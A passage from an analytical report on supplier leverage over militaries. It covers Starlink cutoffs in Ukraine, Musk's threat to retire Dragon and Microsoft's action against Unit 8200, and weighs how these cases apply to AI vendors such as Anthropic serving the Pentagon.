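Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had ordered a shutdown of Starlink in parts of Ukraine, including the Kherson region, during a Ukrainian offensive in late September 2022. According to the report, at least a hundred dishes went offline, drones lost their connections, and troops failed to surround the town of Beryslav, which Ukraine later recaptured. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. If Reuters is right, this is the only case in this section in which a supplier interrupted an army's service during combat.

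Musk's reported reason for the shutdown was fear that Ukrainian advances would provoke Russia to use nuclear weapons. Because he wasn't punishing Ukraine for breaking a promise, the shutdown gave Ukrainian commanders no reason to follow SpaceX's rules, though it did give them a reason to distrust the company.

SpaceX made a different threat in September 2022, over money. It told the Pentagon in a letter that it could not fund Ukraine's Starlink service indefinitely, and asked the department to take over the cost. CNN published the letter in mid-October, and Musk dropped the demand two days later after heavy criticism. By June 2023 the Pentagon had signed a contract to pay for Starlink in Ukraine, which gave the US government a formal say in a service that had partly depended on donations. In September 2023, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall said the military needed assurances that commercial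 systems would be available in wartime before it could rely on them.

In March 2025 Musk wrote that Ukraine's "entire front line would collapse" if he turned Starlink off. Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, replied that Poland was paying about $50 million a year for the service and would look for other suppliers if SpaceX proved unreliable. Musk told him there was no substitute, but promised never to turn off the dishes, however much he disagreed with policy on Ukraine.

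Ukraine's allies kept looking for alternatives to Starlink despite the promise, but three years after the Kherson incident they still couldn't leave it. Even before the promise, Germany was paying for Ukraine to use satellites belonging to Eutelsat, a French company. But in April 2025 Ukraine had fewer than 1,000 Eutelsat terminals, compared with about 50,000 from Starlink. The European Union has ordered its own network of about 290 satellites, which it doesn't expect to enter full service until around 2030.

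A more precise cutoff came in February 2026, this time against Russia. Russian units had been using smuggled Starlink dishes, some of them on drones. SpaceX and the Ukrainian government limited service in Ukraine to dishes on an approved list, which disconnected many of the Russian ones. This didn't harm Ukrainian troops because Ukraine had told SpaceX which dishes were legitimate. An AI vendor that wanted to cut off only a Pentagon unit it suspected of misuse would need similar help from the Pentagon, which is much less likely to give it.

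### The threat to retire Dragon

SpaceX also builds Dragon, the capsule that carries astronauts to the International Space Station. NASA is a civilian agency, but in 2025 it depended on SpaceX more heavily than the Pentagon ever depended on Claude, because Dragon was the only American spacecraft regularly flying crews. Boeing's Starliner, its intended rival, had returned from a troubled test flight in 2024 without its two astronauts, and Dragon had to bring them home.

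On 5 June 2025, during a public quarrel with Elon Musk, President Trump suggested cancelling the government contracts of Musk's companies. Musk answered that SpaceX would immediately begin decommissioning its Dragon spacecraft. He was not responding to any misuse of SpaceX's products, so the company had no misuse to detect or prove. A few hours later, a stranger on X advised both men to cool off, and Musk withdrew the threat.

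Musk backed down without winning a concession, which should make a similar threat less believable next time. Carrying out the threat would have lost SpaceX contracts worth about $5 billion and probably much of its other government work. But officials also learned that the head of a critical supplier might threaten on impulse to withdraw a spacecraft. The threat therefore weakened deterrence by making SpaceX look both less likely to punish bad behaviour and more likely to harm a customer that had done nothing wrong.

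Within days, the Washington Post reported that NASA and Pentagon officials had been urging SpaceX's competitors to develop alternative rockets and spacecraft faster. The administration also reviewed SpaceX's contracts but concluded that most were too important to cancel, according to the Wall Street Journal. Neither Trump nor Musk carried out his threat, which would have badly hurt his own side.

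NASA wanted a replacement but could not find one. In November 2025 it cut Boeing's planned Starliner missions from six to four, with the last two optional, and decided that the next flight would carry only cargo.

### How far the cases apply to AI models

| Case | What the supplier knew, and how | What it did | Timing | Customer's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Unit 8200 | Storage and AI use, from business records, after a press report | Disabled some services for one unit | 50 days after the report | Reportedly moved the data beforehand, and later moved other work to rivals |
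| Nimbus | Makes little difference, because the contract reportedly bars suspension | Nothing | Agreed in 2021, before any dispute | The contract is itself the defence |
| Starlink, 2022 | Location of each dish, from running the network | Refused coverage near Crimea, and reportedly cut it around Kherson | Probably minutes | Firmer contracts and a slow search for alternatives |
| Dragon | Nothing to detect | Threatened to retire the spacecraft | Withdrawn within hours | Officials pressed rivals to move faster |

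After each interruption or threat, the customer or the governments paying for the service looked for another supplier. This may be a general pattern, but three cases are weak evidence for it. Even if only half of all customers reacted this way, three in a row would do so one time in eight, and SpaceX was the supplier in two of the three cases. We also know only about cases that became public. If a private threat persuaded a general to stop a surveillance programme, neither the general nor the supplier would have much reason to announce it. The public record therefore probably makes threats look less effective than they are.

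Replacing an AI model is more like replacing cloud storage than replacing a satellite network. Ukraine's allies couldn't quickly launch thousands of satellites, but Unit 8200 apparently found another cloud provider within days, and the Pentagon moved most of its classified work off Claude within about six months. A military that changes models also has no archive of calls to retrieve, because the model's vendor doesn't usually hold the only copy of the customer's data.

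An AI vendor would find it harder to investigate as Microsoft did. Microsoft ran the servers and billed for the storage, so its ordinary records contained useful evidence. An AI vendor may not have even the usage figures for a classified network. A transcript of an hour's conversation also takes up about a thousandth of the space of an hour of the recordings in the Netherlands, so a model could process an entire population's calls without the enormous storage bill that helped Microsoft check the story.

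Microsoft's case differs from Anthropic's mainly because Israel is a foreign customer. Israel could move its business, but it could not exclude Microsoft from American military systems or threaten Microsoft's executives with American prosecution. The US government doesn't appear to have punished Microsoft for the cutoff. Microsoft also risked legal trouble in Europe if it did nothing, whereas the greatest danger to Anthropic came from its customer. An allied army that uses an American model therefore has more reason than the Pentagon to believe its vendor might cut it off.
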